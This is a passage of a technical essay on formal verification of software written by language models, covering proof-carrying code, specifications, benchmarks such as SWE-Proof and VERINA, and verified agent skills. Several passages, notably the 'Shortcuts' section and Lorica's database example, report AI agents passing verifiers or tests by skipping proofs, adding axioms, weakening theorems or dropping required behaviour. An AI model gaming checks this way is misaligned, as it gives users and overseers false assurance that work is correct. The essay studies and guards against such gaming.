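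Ordinary compilers produce this information without help from the programmer, but it guarantees little. Necula and Lee noted that Java's bytecode types can't express the rule about the tag and the data word, or show that a program stays within the bounds of an array. Java checks array bounds while the program runs, and WebAssembly does the same for its memory.

With eBPF, the successor to the Berkeley Packet Filter, Linux analyses each program itself instead of requiring a proof from the producer. The analyser grew from about 7,300 lines of code in 2019 to about 17,900 in 2023, all of which belong to the trusted base. It also rejects some safe programs, a problem that *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) identifies as serious for developers.

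Full proofs had several disadvantages. They could grow exponentially with the length of the program, especially if it contained long sequences of tests, although Necula and Lee never saw this in their examples. Each proof also serves only one policy, and *CSE 227*, a set of university course notes, points out that a compiler can't prepare a proof for a policy it hasn't been given. Necula also warned that for code to circulate widely, all receivers would have to adopt the same logic.

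The greatest obstacle was probably that hardly anyone could supply the proofs. A program with a loop needs an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop, and a person often has to find it. Necula and Lee had to write one by hand for a checksum routine of only 39 instructions. Necula doubted that the method would scale to realistic programs and had more hope for certifying compilers, which produce a proof along with the machine code. Such a compiler can prove that the machine code keeps properties the source language already guarantees, such as type safety, but it can't prove on its own that a program respects a payment limit.

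### Language models as producers

A language model suits the producer's role because nobody has to trust the producer. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) presents a prototype built on this basis and calls the approach proof-carrying code completions. The user chooses safety properties from a list, such as that no file path contains `..`, which refers to the parent folder. Generated code can reach the file system only through a fixed set of operations, and the tool attaches preconditions to the dangerous ones. The model writes its program in Dafny, which accepts the program only if it can prove that every call meets the preconditions. If Dafny rejects the program, the model gets the errors and tries again, up to five attempts in all.

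The case study was a function that adds a file name to the path of a documents folder. GPT-4's Python version joined the two, so a name such as `../../../etc/passwd` leads out of the folder to a system file. GPT-4's first attempt in Dafny passed verification and cost about 11 cents.

The Dafny function also just joins the folder and the name. It meets the preconditions by requiring its own caller to prove that the name contains no dangerous pattern. If the name comes from an email attachment, some other part of the program still has to test it. This is a legitimate way to build a proof, but the case study leaves out that test, which is the hard part. Kamran and colleagues also wrote the preconditions by hand, and the user has to trust Dafny and its SMT solver, which are far larger than five pages of C.

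Models have since become capable of much larger proofs. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) used AI agents to write Lean proofs that the bytecode of 35 real smart contracts behaves as a readable specification allows. These contracts are programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and often control large sums of money. The proofs start from a description of the Ethereum machine, much as Appel and Felty recommended, and require nothing from the compiler. An auditor can check the proof and then read the specification instead of the bytecode.

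The proofs for the nine contracts that the researchers measured in detail ran from about 20,000 to 200,000 lines, and Lean took between 4 and 46 minutes to check each one. The largest contract has only 24 kilobytes of bytecode. The 1996 proofs took a few milliseconds to check, but they covered only memory access and termination, while the contract proofs cover nearly everything a contract does. Checks that take minutes are acceptable for a contract, whose bytecode never changes once it is on the blockchain, but they would be a nuisance for a script that an assistant downloads during a task.

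A proof about bytecode also applies to only one compiled version. When Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou recompiled one contract from the same source using the compiler's other translation method, the agent needed eleven hours to adapt the proof.

### Proofs for packages and skills

Software libraries would be an obvious use for such proofs, because the usual safeguards check where code comes from. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a blog post by a former doctoral student of Necula's, describes how a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package, event-stream, and added malicious code that became active only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. A signature couldn't have protected users, because the new maintainer was entitled to sign the code, but a proof could have if the policy had ruled out what the new code did. For the assistant's PDF library, a suitable policy might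 be that it reads only the file it receives and never opens a network connection. Many applications would want the same policy, so they could all use the same proof.

The post suggests that AI agents could trade new abilities in this way. They already download skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular task. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) argues that if people must approve every irreversible action of an unverified skill, they will soon approve everything without looking. It proposes labelling each skill with how far it has been verified and requiring human approval only for what remains unverified. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents a tool that analyses a skill and issues a checkable certificate that the skill can't exceed its declared permissions. The certificate covers only the behaviour that the tool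 models.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) comes closest to the 1996 design. A "proof-carrying skill" comes with evidence that its actions stay within the permissions it declares, and the program that loads the skill repeats every analysis itself. In Metere's example, a skill that summarises web pages turns out to write to a cache folder it had not declared.

The published software searches the text of scripts for patterns that match dangerous operations, so it can miss any operation the patterns don't cover. Passing this test is useful evidence that a script is safe, but it isn't a proof, so the software is weaker than its name suggests. The loader also requires a signature from an approved party, which brings back some of the trust that proof-carrying code was meant to remove.

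The consequences of a mistake are serious because, once a skill passes, the system stops asking a person to approve the irreversible actions that the skill declared. A skill that declares payments could pay anyone any amount without the owner's approval, unless the policy also covered payees and amounts.

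## Writing down what the software should do

A proof covers what its specification states and nothing else. The Lean type for a sorting function, for example, needed a second condition to rule out a function that always returns an empty list. That condition is easy to get wrong. For the input 2, 1, 1, the obvious candidates allow these wrong outputs:

| Conditions on the output | A wrong output they allow |
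| --- | --- |
| sorted | the empty list |
| sorted, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| sorted, same length, same set of values | 1, 2, 2 |
| sorted, each value as often as in the input | none |

A proof checker can't tell which of the four the developer wanted.

Coding agents find gaps in stated requirements. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the change passed the tests. A proof would have exposed the problem only if someone had written down that the database must keep its data.

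Specifications can also go wrong through their assumptions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to translate a deliberately false statement into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A milder fault is an assumption that excludes inputs the program will receive in practice. If the specification of an invoice reader assumes that every amount is positive, the proof doesn't cover credit notes.

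### Rules nobody wrote down

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules. Most automatic tools look for failures that are wrong in any program, such as crashes, which a logic bug may not cause. In *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, Antipov (2026) describes a logic bug from the study that let any local user change the owner of system files through a macOS helper program with full administrative rights. The attack doesn't corrupt memory, so hardware protections against memory errors don't stop it.

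The researchers tested four ways of finding such bugs on 21 known cases from a database, an image library and two compression libraries. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the results for Claude Mythos 5. The model received the faulty source code and, in half of the trials, the rule that the bug broke. It had to supply an input that gave different results in the faulty and repaired versions.

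| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which runs code on unknowns instead of values | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing, which runs code on masses of generated inputs | 0 | 1 |

No checker verifies the informal proofs. When the model was given the rule, it found every bug this way, so for more than half of the bugs it had lacked only a statement of what the code should do. The count of 13 for symbolic execution overstates what that method achieved, because the model found those bugs by reading the code and the engine confirmed only two. The set is small, and Antipov notes that newer models remember some of the old bugs. But memory should help with or without the rule, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

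Models are getting better at working out the rules. When they reviewed code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The informal proofs also exposed more than a hundred faults in the analyser that Linux uses to decide whether to admit eBPF programs. One of them, present since 2020, let through a dangerous memory read that an attacker could use to gain higher privileges.

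### Specifications for 500 real issues

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gave every issue a formal specification and a proof that a repaired version of the code satisfies it. Earlier benchmarks for verified code mostly used small exercises and supplied the specification.

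One issue concerns matplotlib, a plotting library. When a user drew a histogram as an outline, the vertical axis didn't stretch to fit it. The library had calculated the bounds of the plot from a simplified set of points, so parts of the outline fell outside. For a plot with at least one point, the specification amounts to this:

```lean
def TightBox (points : List (Rat × Rat))
    (left right bottom top : Rat) : Prop :=
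  (∀ p ∈ points, left ≤ p.1 ∧ p.1 ≤ right ∧
                 bottom ≤ p.2 ∧ p.2 ≤ top) ∧
  (∃ p ∈ points, p.1 = left)   ∧ (∃ p ∈ points, p.1 = right) ∧
  (∃ p ∈ points, p.2 = bottom) ∧ (∃ p ∈ points, p.2 = top)
```

The condition that starts with ∀ requires every point to be inside the box. On its own, it would allow a box that is far too large, so the other four conditions require each side to touch a point.

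The repaired code calls an existing function, `sampledVertices`, with simplification turned off. Verifying that function and everything it calls, directly or indirectly, would be far too much work. Ma and colleagues instead assume without proof, as an axiom, that the function returns exactly the original points in their original order when simplification is off. An axiom only has to state what the proof needs. For 350 of the 500 issues, none of the three verification tools they used needed any axioms. Across all the issues, Nagini, which verifies Python with an SMT solver, needed 264 axioms, while Lean needed three because the agents could usually define the existing function outright.

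Agents that could see the official fix and the hidden tests wrote the specifications, axioms and proofs. An issue entered the benchmark only after passing a series of checks, many of them aimed at the specification. The repaired code had to pass verification, and the original faulty code had to fail. The researchers' software then made small changes to the repaired code, such as swapping one operator, and most of the altered versions had to fail too. Other language models looked for correct code that the specification rejected and wrong code that it accepted. They also tried to reconstruct the fix from the specification, which was not supposed to reveal it.

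To check the axioms, the researchers ran the real functions on generated inputs and rejected any axiom that failed even once. They also compared the verified code with the project's repaired Python code on at least 100,000 inputs per issue, and an auditor reviewed both versions operation by operation. Proofs could not use `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or similar ways to skip proof steps.

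The Lean files are long compared with the small repairs they deal with. The typical official fix adds four lines and removes two, while the typical Lean file, which contains the specification, the repaired code and the proof, has 107 lines.

Ma and colleagues name three gaps that they say no formal guarantee can close:

- Nobody can prove that a specification matches what people meant by an issue written in ordinary language.
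- An axiom is a statement in the verifier's language about a Python function, and only tests and audits connect the two.
- The proof is about a version of the repair in the verifier's language, but the project runs the Python patch.

For Lean, the comparison between the verified code and the patch relies on an agent's Python translation, which Ma and colleagues call the weakest link. Their claim that verified code resolves the issue is therefore well tested but not proved. The gap between intention and specification is permanent, but the other two gaps seem closable with enough work. Tolmach and Klaus recommend mechanical translation based on a formal definition of the source language, ideally with a proof that the translator is correct, as CompCert has for C. For Python, that would be a very large project.

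### What a correct specification was worth

Ma and colleagues then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8 under various conditions. Where the agent had a verifier, the figures are averages over the three tools.

| What the agent had | Passes the hidden tests | Passes the tests and a stricter check | The stricter check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The issue | 85.0% | 58.2% | a search for inputs on which the patch and the official fix differ |
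| The issue and a verifier | 84.8% | 84.7% | a proof against the agent's own specification |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 95.1% | 94.2% | a proof against that specification |
| A correct plain-language specification | 97.8% | 80.0% | a search for inputs on which the patch and the official fix differ |

Given only the issue, Opus produced patches that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of issues, but many of these patches were flawed. The auditor found differences from the official fix for 26.8% of all issues. The paper calls this a quarter of the passing patches, but it is nearly a third of them. Some of the differences may concern cases that the issue left open, where either behaviour would be acceptable, so the true share of wrong patches is probably somewhat lower.

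A correct formal specification raised the pass rate on the hidden tests from 85.0% to 95.1%. Part of this gain came from knowing which functions to change, since that information alone raised the rate to 88.2%. Much of the rest probably came from knowing what the tests required. In one issue in the scikit-learn library, the report proposed limiting certain thresholds to at most 1, but the hidden test required the first threshold to be infinity. Nobody could have derived that from the report, so the specification had to include it. The plain-language specification raised the rate further, to 97.8%, so the gain didn't depend on formal notation.

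With formal notation, the result can be checked by proof. The table reports 94.2% for formal notation and 80.0% for plain language, but these figures come from different checks. The auditors searched for inputs on which the plain-language patches failed. For the formal ones, a verifier checked a translated version of the repair, and a panel of models judged whether the translation matched the patch. Using the same search on both groups would have been a fairer comparison.

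When Opus wrote its own specification and verified its code against it, it solved no more issues than before. Requiring a proof against that specification barely changed the pass rate, yet auditors rejected half of the specifications behind the successful patches. For unsuccessful patches, they rejected 92%. (Hard issues probably lead to both bad specifications and bad patches, so one need not cause the other.)

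The researchers also tested specification writing as a separate task, and 56% of the specifications passed the audit. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered too little of the behaviour the issue required. A repair often involves several functions, and Opus would describe one of them correctly and leave the others unconstrained. Only about 13% had the opposite fault and rejected correct code. In the invoice assistant, Opus might specify the daily limit correctly for the payment function but omit it for the function that retries failed payments.

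*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on much easier problems. Six models wrote Rocq specifications for 164 short programming exercises. To test a specification, a model tries to prove that the specification allows a known input and output. The proof should succeed for every correct output, and no proof should exist for a wrong one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, met this standard on 28% of the exercises and the worst on 1%.

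These scores reflect skill at proving more than skill at specifying. Experts had written reference specifications for the same exercises, and even the model best at these proofs could prove all the correct pairs for only 30.5% of the exercises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof is inconclusive. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The 56% from SWE-Proof is the better guide to what models can do now, and it concerns the harder problem of deciding how much of a program to describe.

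### Where specifications come from

The specifications that take the least work are rules that every program should obey. In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) calls these universal properties and contrasts them with rules specific to one program, such as one vote per voter. Because nobody has to rewrite universal properties for each program, they suit verifying many programs at once. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In the invoice assistant, such properties can ensure that a damaged file doesn't crash the program, but not that the program pays the right amount.

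Where code calculates something, a slow program can be the specification. De Moura, in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, suggests that a person and a model first write an inefficient version that is obviously correct, and that the model then write a fast one and prove the two equivalent. Developers already test code this way. matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, considers comparison with a known right answer by far the most important technique for testing algorithms, and recommends writing a slow version to supply it. For speed, the assistant might keep a running total of the day's payments. The slow version adds up the payment log every time:

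```lean
def spentToday (log : List Payment) (today : Date) : Int :=
  ((log.filter (fun p => p.date == today)).map (·.euros)).sum
```

The proof obligation is that the running total always equals `spentToday`. With a little help, an owner could read the definition of `spentToday` and agree to it. But any mistake in the underlying idea will be in both versions. If the log records dates in universal time, a payment made in Berlin half an hour after midnight counts towards the previous day's limit in both.

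For some programs, nobody can write a slow version because nobody knows the right answer. In *Testing code when you don't know the right answer*, Leth (2026) describes writing code that reads a food journal and lists foods that might be causing the user's symptoms. Neither Leth nor the user can tell whether the list is right, so Leth invented journals with a known trigger food and checked whether the code found it. This is a sensible test, but it can't become a specification for real journals.

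A round-trip law relates two functions that undo each other. De Moura's example is the theorem that decompressing data compressed with the lean-zip library returns the original, for any input under a gigabyte. The law is one line long and doesn't mention how the compression works. It also doesn't require any compression, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. If the assistant's code for writing payment orders swaps the payer and the payee, and its code for reading them swaps the two back, the round trip succeeds but the bank still receives an order with the payer and payee swapped.

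A published standard would expose that mistake, because somebody else wrote it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for that format. Somebody still has to translate a standard's prose into logic. A model may also formalise the document instead of the program it was asked to describe. Tolmach and Klaus mention a team that asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm to keep its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

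Most programs follow no standard, but their code contains clues about what they should do. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues extracted rules from source code by inferring what its programmers must have believed. Code that reads through a pointer implies that the programmer believed the pointer wasn't null. A later test for null contradicts that belief, so either the read or the test is probably a mistake. More recently, Anthropic built an agent that infers properties from type annotations, function names and comments, then writes tests for them. Rules inferred this way reflect what programmers believed, so if everyone made the same mistake, it would be inferred as a rule.

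Mutation, which means deliberately changing the code and verifying it again, helps to find what a specification leaves out. For example, a specification may require that the day's approved payments total at most 5,000 euros. If a tool changes "at most" to "less than" in the code, the program refuses a payment that would bring the total to exactly 5,000, but it still verifies. So does a version that refuses every payment. The owner might not mind the first change, but the second shows that the specification doesn't require the assistant to pay anyone.

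Finally, somebody has to confirm that the specification is what the user wanted, and most users can't read logic. De Moura and Kleppmann both expect models to explain specifications in plain language, and Kleppmann considers the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable. The evidence so far is less reassuring. Tolmach and Klaus cite one study in which an agent got 89.5% of its Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, models that judged specifications written for Verus missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

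A paraphrase also has the same gaps as the original. If a specification doesn't cover duplicate invoices, an accurate paraphrase won't either, and the owner may not notice. It would probably work better to show the owner behaviour that the specification allows, such as two payments for one invoice, and ask whether it is acceptable. Mutation tools and the test pairs of Yang and colleagues already provide such examples.

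### How much of an application can have a specification

Kleppmann argues that once models write the proofs, the challenge will be specifying the software correctly, and that this is far easier than writing proofs by hand. De Moura goes further and expects specification to become the core discipline of software engineering, because good engineers already know what they want to build and only lack a practical way to prove they have built it.

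The objection is that much of an ordinary application doesn't resemble a compression library. Its screens have to make sense to people, it relies on services that other companies run, and its owners keep changing what they want it to do. Lorica is sympathetic to de Moura's argument but still advises teams not to start by verifying whole applications.

SWE-Proof gives some support to the optimists. Ma and colleagues also tried their method on 266 larger tasks from a tool for configuring servers, a library website and a desktop web browser, and produced specifications that passed every check for 242 of them. Twenty-two of the other 24 failed with all three tools because the change didn't affect any value that the specification could refer to. Most of these changes only moved or renamed code. The specifications for the larger tasks also needed no more functions than those for the small ones,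 because usually only a small part of a big patch changes behaviour. But the researchers started from the correct patch, which the developers of a new application don't have. The descriptions of the larger tasks were also no longer than those of the small ones, even though the tasks involved about ten times as much code, so more of the intention went unstated.

Kleppmann and de Moura are right about the invoice assistant's rules on money. Lorica's examples for a payment system are that money can't disappear during a transfer and that nobody can be charged twice for one transaction. Such rules are short and seldom change, and breaking them is expensive. The same is true of the approved list, the daily limit and the rule that only the owner can change them.

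Even these rules require decisions. "Pay each invoice at most once" depends on what counts as the same invoice. Two suppliers may both send an invoice numbered 1001, and one supplier may send a corrected version under the old number. If the connection to the bank fails after the assistant sends an order, the payment may or may not have gone through. To avoid paying twice, the assistant must not simply resend the order, so it may have to check with the bank or the owner. A developer who writes only code also makes these choices, often without noticing. Writing a specification makes them explicit, which de Moura rightly counts as a benefit, although somebody has to spend time on each choice.

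The sceptics are right about outside services. A specification of the bank's API is an axiom about somebody else's program. Ma and colleagues could test their axioms millions of times because the functions belonged to frozen copies of the projects. The bank can change its service at any time, and the program can then fail even though the proof still passes. Developers can state what they assume about the bank and have the program check each reply, but they can't prove that the assumption will stay true.

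A specification can require that the amount on the confirmation screen equals the amount in the payment order, and this is well worth proving. But it can't establish that a tired user will read the amount before pressing the button. Developers have to observe real users to learn that, and they will often change the design as a result.

Changes to requirements are less of a problem than they used to be. If the owner replaces the single daily limit with one for each supplier, a model can rewrite the code and the proof, and the owner mainly has to approve the new rule. Lorica points out that ordinary requirements documents tend to stop matching the code over time, whereas a tool can check a formal specification at every change. But for features that change every week, people may spend longer agreeing on the specification than the feature lasts. Tests are probably better for those features, as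 long as they can make payments only through code that enforces the stable rules.

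## How language models write proofs and keep them valid

Given a specification, language models now use trial and error to write a program and prove that it meets the specification. A model proposes a program and a proof, a verifier checks them, and the model revises them until the verifier accepts them or the budget runs out. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, where a model works from an informal description and nobody proves anything about the result.

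### One loop and its invariant

Suppose the invoice assistant has to work through a batch of invoices without exceeding the day's limit. Given the first three lines below as a specification in Dafny, a model might write the rest:

```dafny
method PayAll(amounts: seq<int>, limit: int) returns (spent: int)
  requires limit >= 0
  ensures spent <= limit
{
  spent := 0;
  var left := limit;
  for i := 0 to |amounts|
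    invariant spent <= limit
  {
    if 0 < amounts[i] <= left {
      spent := spent + amounts[i];
      left := left - amounts[i];
    }
  }
}
```

Dafny can't try every possible batch, so it relies on the loop's invariant. It checks that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the `ensures` line at the end. For the variables the loop changes, Dafny can use only what the invariant states.

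The program is correct and the invariant is true, but Dafny rejects them. The invariant allows a state in which the limit is 5,000, `spent` is 4,900 and `left` is 3,000. An invoice for 900 euros would then pass the test and bring `spent` to 5,800. The program can never get into this state, because `left` would really be 100, but the invariant doesn't rule it out. Dafny reports that it could not prove that the loop maintains the invariant, and the model tries again with a stronger one:

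```dafny
    invariant spent + left == limit
    invariant left >= 0
```

At the start, `spent` is 0 and `left` equals the limit, which is not negative, so the two add up to the limit. Paying an amount a raises `spent` by a and lowers `left` by a, so their sum stays the same, and `left` stays at least 0 because the program pays only if a ≤ `left`. Skipping an invoice changes neither value. At the end, `spent` equals the limit minus `left`, so it is at most the limit, and Dafny accepts the program.

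The model could also have changed the program. If the loop had no `left` and tested whether `spent + amounts[i] <= limit`, the original invariant would have been enough. The shape of the program affects how hard the proof is, so it helps to plan them together. *P³* (2026) has the model sketch a matching program and proof before it writes either. On VERINA, a set of 189 small Lean tasks, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 60.8%, when it wrote the program first, to 72.0%.

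In a proof assistant, the model also gets the goal that it still has to prove. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) gives an example in Rocq. The model has to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", but its last step supplies a proof of P where the goal is Q. The software around the model sends it the failing line, the error message and the open goal, Q. The software also stops any step that runs for more than 300 seconds, because some automatic proof steps search forever without reporting an error.

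Proofs about larger programs need lemmas, which are smaller theorems that the main proof uses. The model has to come up with these too, and it can try out ideas quickly. In *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a public service that completes Lean proofs, the model tests single steps against the current goal before writing them into the file. It does most of its reasoning in the first third of a search and then mainly tests steps. Checking takes about 9% of the time, and generating the model's output takes 86%.

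### Shortcuts

When a proof is wrong, the model has to try again, but a wrong proof can't make a false theorem pass unless the checker has a flaw. However, the loop rewards any file the verifier accepts, and some of those files don't prove what the user asked for.

The simplest shortcut is to leave the proof unfinished. Lean's `sorry` and Rocq's `Admitted` let a file compile with a proof missing. In Dafny, a model can write `assume false`, which lets it prove any claim that comes after. A model can also add the goal as an axiom or weaken the theorem, for instance by replacing the `ensures` condition with `true`. Lean's `implemented_by` attribute is a subtler loophole because it makes the compiled program run different code from the code in the proof.

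Bursuc and colleagues searched the model's output for such patterns and let it fill in only marked gaps in the file. They had also expected models to open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, which would comment out the specification in between, but no model did. EUREKA has a stricter final check, in which a separate program rebuilds the user's original file, confirms that the theorems and all the definitions they use are unchanged, rejects any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, and runs the proof through Lean's checker again.

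Checking proofs for disallowed axioms can lower an agent's score. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports results on 100 proof tasks from existing Lean projects. With Claude Opus 5, its agent solved all 100 under the benchmark's own rules, but only 96 without disallowed axioms. At a lower reasoning setting, those counts were 100 and 89.

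No check of this kind can detect that a specification is too weak. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to compare each verified program with the algorithm that the task described. In Dafny, 55.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's solutions verified, but only 40.3% also passed this comparison. Some of the verified programs that failed it had used `assume`. Others implemented a simpler algorithm, such as one that tracks connected groups but omits the step that makes this fast. These simpler programs met the specification, which had no speed requirement.

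A failed proof search is also hard to interpret, because the theorem may be false. Some agents therefore try to prove its negation. EUREKA proved 188 of VERINA's 189 tasks and refuted the other, whose theorem lacked a necessary precondition.

### From 27% to nearly all

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published the largest vericoding benchmark at the time, with 12,504 specifications. In their tests, at least one of nine models solved 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, usually within five attempts. The best single models solved 18%, 31% and 68%.

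Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, returned to 423 of the Lean tasks eight months later. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them under the old procedure, with five attempts and its reasoning turned off. Yao then turned reasoning on, let the model see its earlier attempts, and gave it a search tool for Lean's mathematical library. The model solved 60.3% of the tasks with 10 calls per task and 95.0% with 50. The model was the same throughout, so the whole gain came from the procedure.

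That procedure helps weaker models much less. GPT-5.4 mini reached 57.0% with 50 calls, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only 24.6%. Yao also tried a design in which a parent agent sent helpers to explore different partial proofs. With GPT-5.4 and the same 50 calls, the first version of this design solved 67.8%, far fewer than the plain loop.

The newest results in Lean leave little room for improvement on these benchmarks:

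| Tasks in Lean | Earlier result | Newest result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 423 vericoding tasks | 24.6% (GPT-5.4, old procedure) | 95.0% (GPT-5.4, 50 calls) |
| VERINA, 189 proofs | 4.9% (OpenAI o3, one attempt) | 188 proved, 1 refuted (EUREKA) |
| AlgoVeri, 77 programs with proofs | 23.4% (GPT-5.3 Codex) | all 77 (EUREKA) |

The 4.9% comes from *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which introduced that benchmark. EUREKA's results date from November 2026. EUREKA uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with publicly downloadable weights and no special training for proofs. The model may take up to 10,000 turns, and if a run fails, another starts from its saved work. The first run solved 89% of VERINA and 86% of AlgoVeri. The median solved task took 19 minutes in total on VERINA and 49 minutes on AlgoVeri. The AlgoVeri figures in the table count every verified program, so some of EUREKA's 77 may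 use simpler algorithms than the task described.

Models may have seen answers to public benchmarks during training. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) offers some evidence that this isn't the main reason its agents succeeded. They proved every theorem in a benchmark of 946 competitive-programming problems, at a median of three minutes each, and no Lean proofs of those theorems existed beforehand. The agents could still have drawn ideas from public Verus proofs of the same problems. The paper doesn't establish how well the results carry over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

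### Why the languages differed

Bursuc and colleagues' three percentages aren't a fair comparison of the languages, because each was tested on a different mix of tasks. AlgoVeri compares them more fairly, using 77 textbook algorithms and data structures whose specifications mean the same in all three languages. The languages ranked in the same order, with Gemini 3 Flash solving 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean, counting only solutions that also matched the requested algorithm.

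Zhao and colleagues tracked how the errors changed over 15 rounds of repair. In Dafny, the model fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and could then work on the logic, while the SMT solver filled in routine steps. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted to the end. The model has to satisfy both Rust's rules and Verus's own notation, and has seen few examples of Verus code. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that don't exist, and it had to write out many steps that a solver would have found in Dafny.

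Verus also requires more proof than Dafny, even when the specifications are identical. Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, so adding two amounts can't overflow. Verus programs normally use Rust's fixed-size integers, so the model has to prove that the sum fits, a condition that Bentley's proof of binary search missed.

Lean's low scores reflected the test procedure more than the language. Bursuc and colleagues pointed out that a person writing Lean sees the remaining goals constantly, whereas their models were shown them only five times per task. Newer agents can query Lean at any point, and the gap with Dafny has closed on these benchmarks. This matters because Lean requires trusting only a small proof checker, rather than an entire SMT solver as Dafny does.

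### Programs that share memory

All the tasks so far concern programs that do one thing at a time. If two threads of the assistant pay invoices at once, both may read that 1,200 euros are left and each pay 900. The proof of `PayAll` doesn't cover this, because it assumes that nothing else changes `left` during the loop.

Separation logic deals with such programs by tracking which part of memory each piece of code may use. Its central operator is ∗, and P ∗ Q means that memory splits into two non-overlapping parts, one satisfying P and the other Q. If a function touches only the first part, a proof about it holds no matter what the second part contains. Two threads that use separate parts therefore can't interfere with each other.

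When threads share memory, the proof can attach an invariant to a lock, such as spent + left = limit. A thread that acquires the lock may assume that the invariant holds. It may break the invariant while it updates the two numbers, but has to restore it before releasing the lock. More complicated sharing needs extra variables that exist only in the proof and record what each thread may still do. Experts can spend days on a single lemma of this kind.

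In July 2026, Kan and colleagues tested whether a general coding agent could write such proofs. They used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and gave it no proof strategy. Their main target was Iris, a Rocq library for separation logic that many verified systems rely on. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in its four core modules, kept the statements and definitions, and asked the agent to prove each lemma again. The agent had no internet access and up to 30 retries per lemma.

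| Lemmas | Number proved | Proved at the first attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core of Iris | 4,257 of 4,257 | 79.2% |
| Rust's standard library (locks, shared pointers and others) | 217 of 217 | 73% |
| Regular languages | 318 of 318 | 75.5% |
| Parts of Iris not yet translated into Lean | 72 of 72 | 90.3% |

The Iris run took about 380 hours of model time. The average lemma took just over five minutes, and the hardest took 4.7 hours. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted in Rocq, which were mostly easier.

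Iris is public, so the model may have seen the original proofs. Kan and colleagues found that the model's proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases, and nobody had written Lean proofs for the last group, although Rocq versions existed. More importantly, experts had already divided the work into lemmas and stated each one correctly. Kan and colleagues' results suggest how much this helps. The material in the last group takes 49 lemmas in Rocq and 72 smaller ones in Lean, and the agent proved 75.5% of the Rocq lemmas on its first attempt.

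### Whole repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of that planning to the agent. It translates parts of 43 real projects into Lean, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. The agent receives the function signatures and specifications and has to write every function and every proof. In a bank example, one specification is that a newly created account has a balance of zero. The specifications apply to whatever functions the agent writes, so one choice of data structure can affect proofs in several files.

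In August 2026, the best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects and proved nothing in the hardest ones. The failures mostly involved properties that span several modules. The agents tended to work on each specification separately, but they needed to build lemmas that many proofs could share. They also rewrote functions to make one proof easier, which broke proofs elsewhere.

Translating an existing proof is easier than writing a new one because its structure is already there. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported a verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The original CompCert proof took six person-years, much of which must have gone into finding the structure that the agents could follow.

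### When the code changes

The projects in Vero stay fixed once the agent finishes. Everyday software changes all the time, and a change can break a proof even if the program still does exactly the same thing. Here is a small Lean function with a proof that its result is below 10:

```lean
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10

theorem lastDigit_lt (n : Nat) : lastDigit n < 10 := by
  unfold lastDigit
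  omega
```

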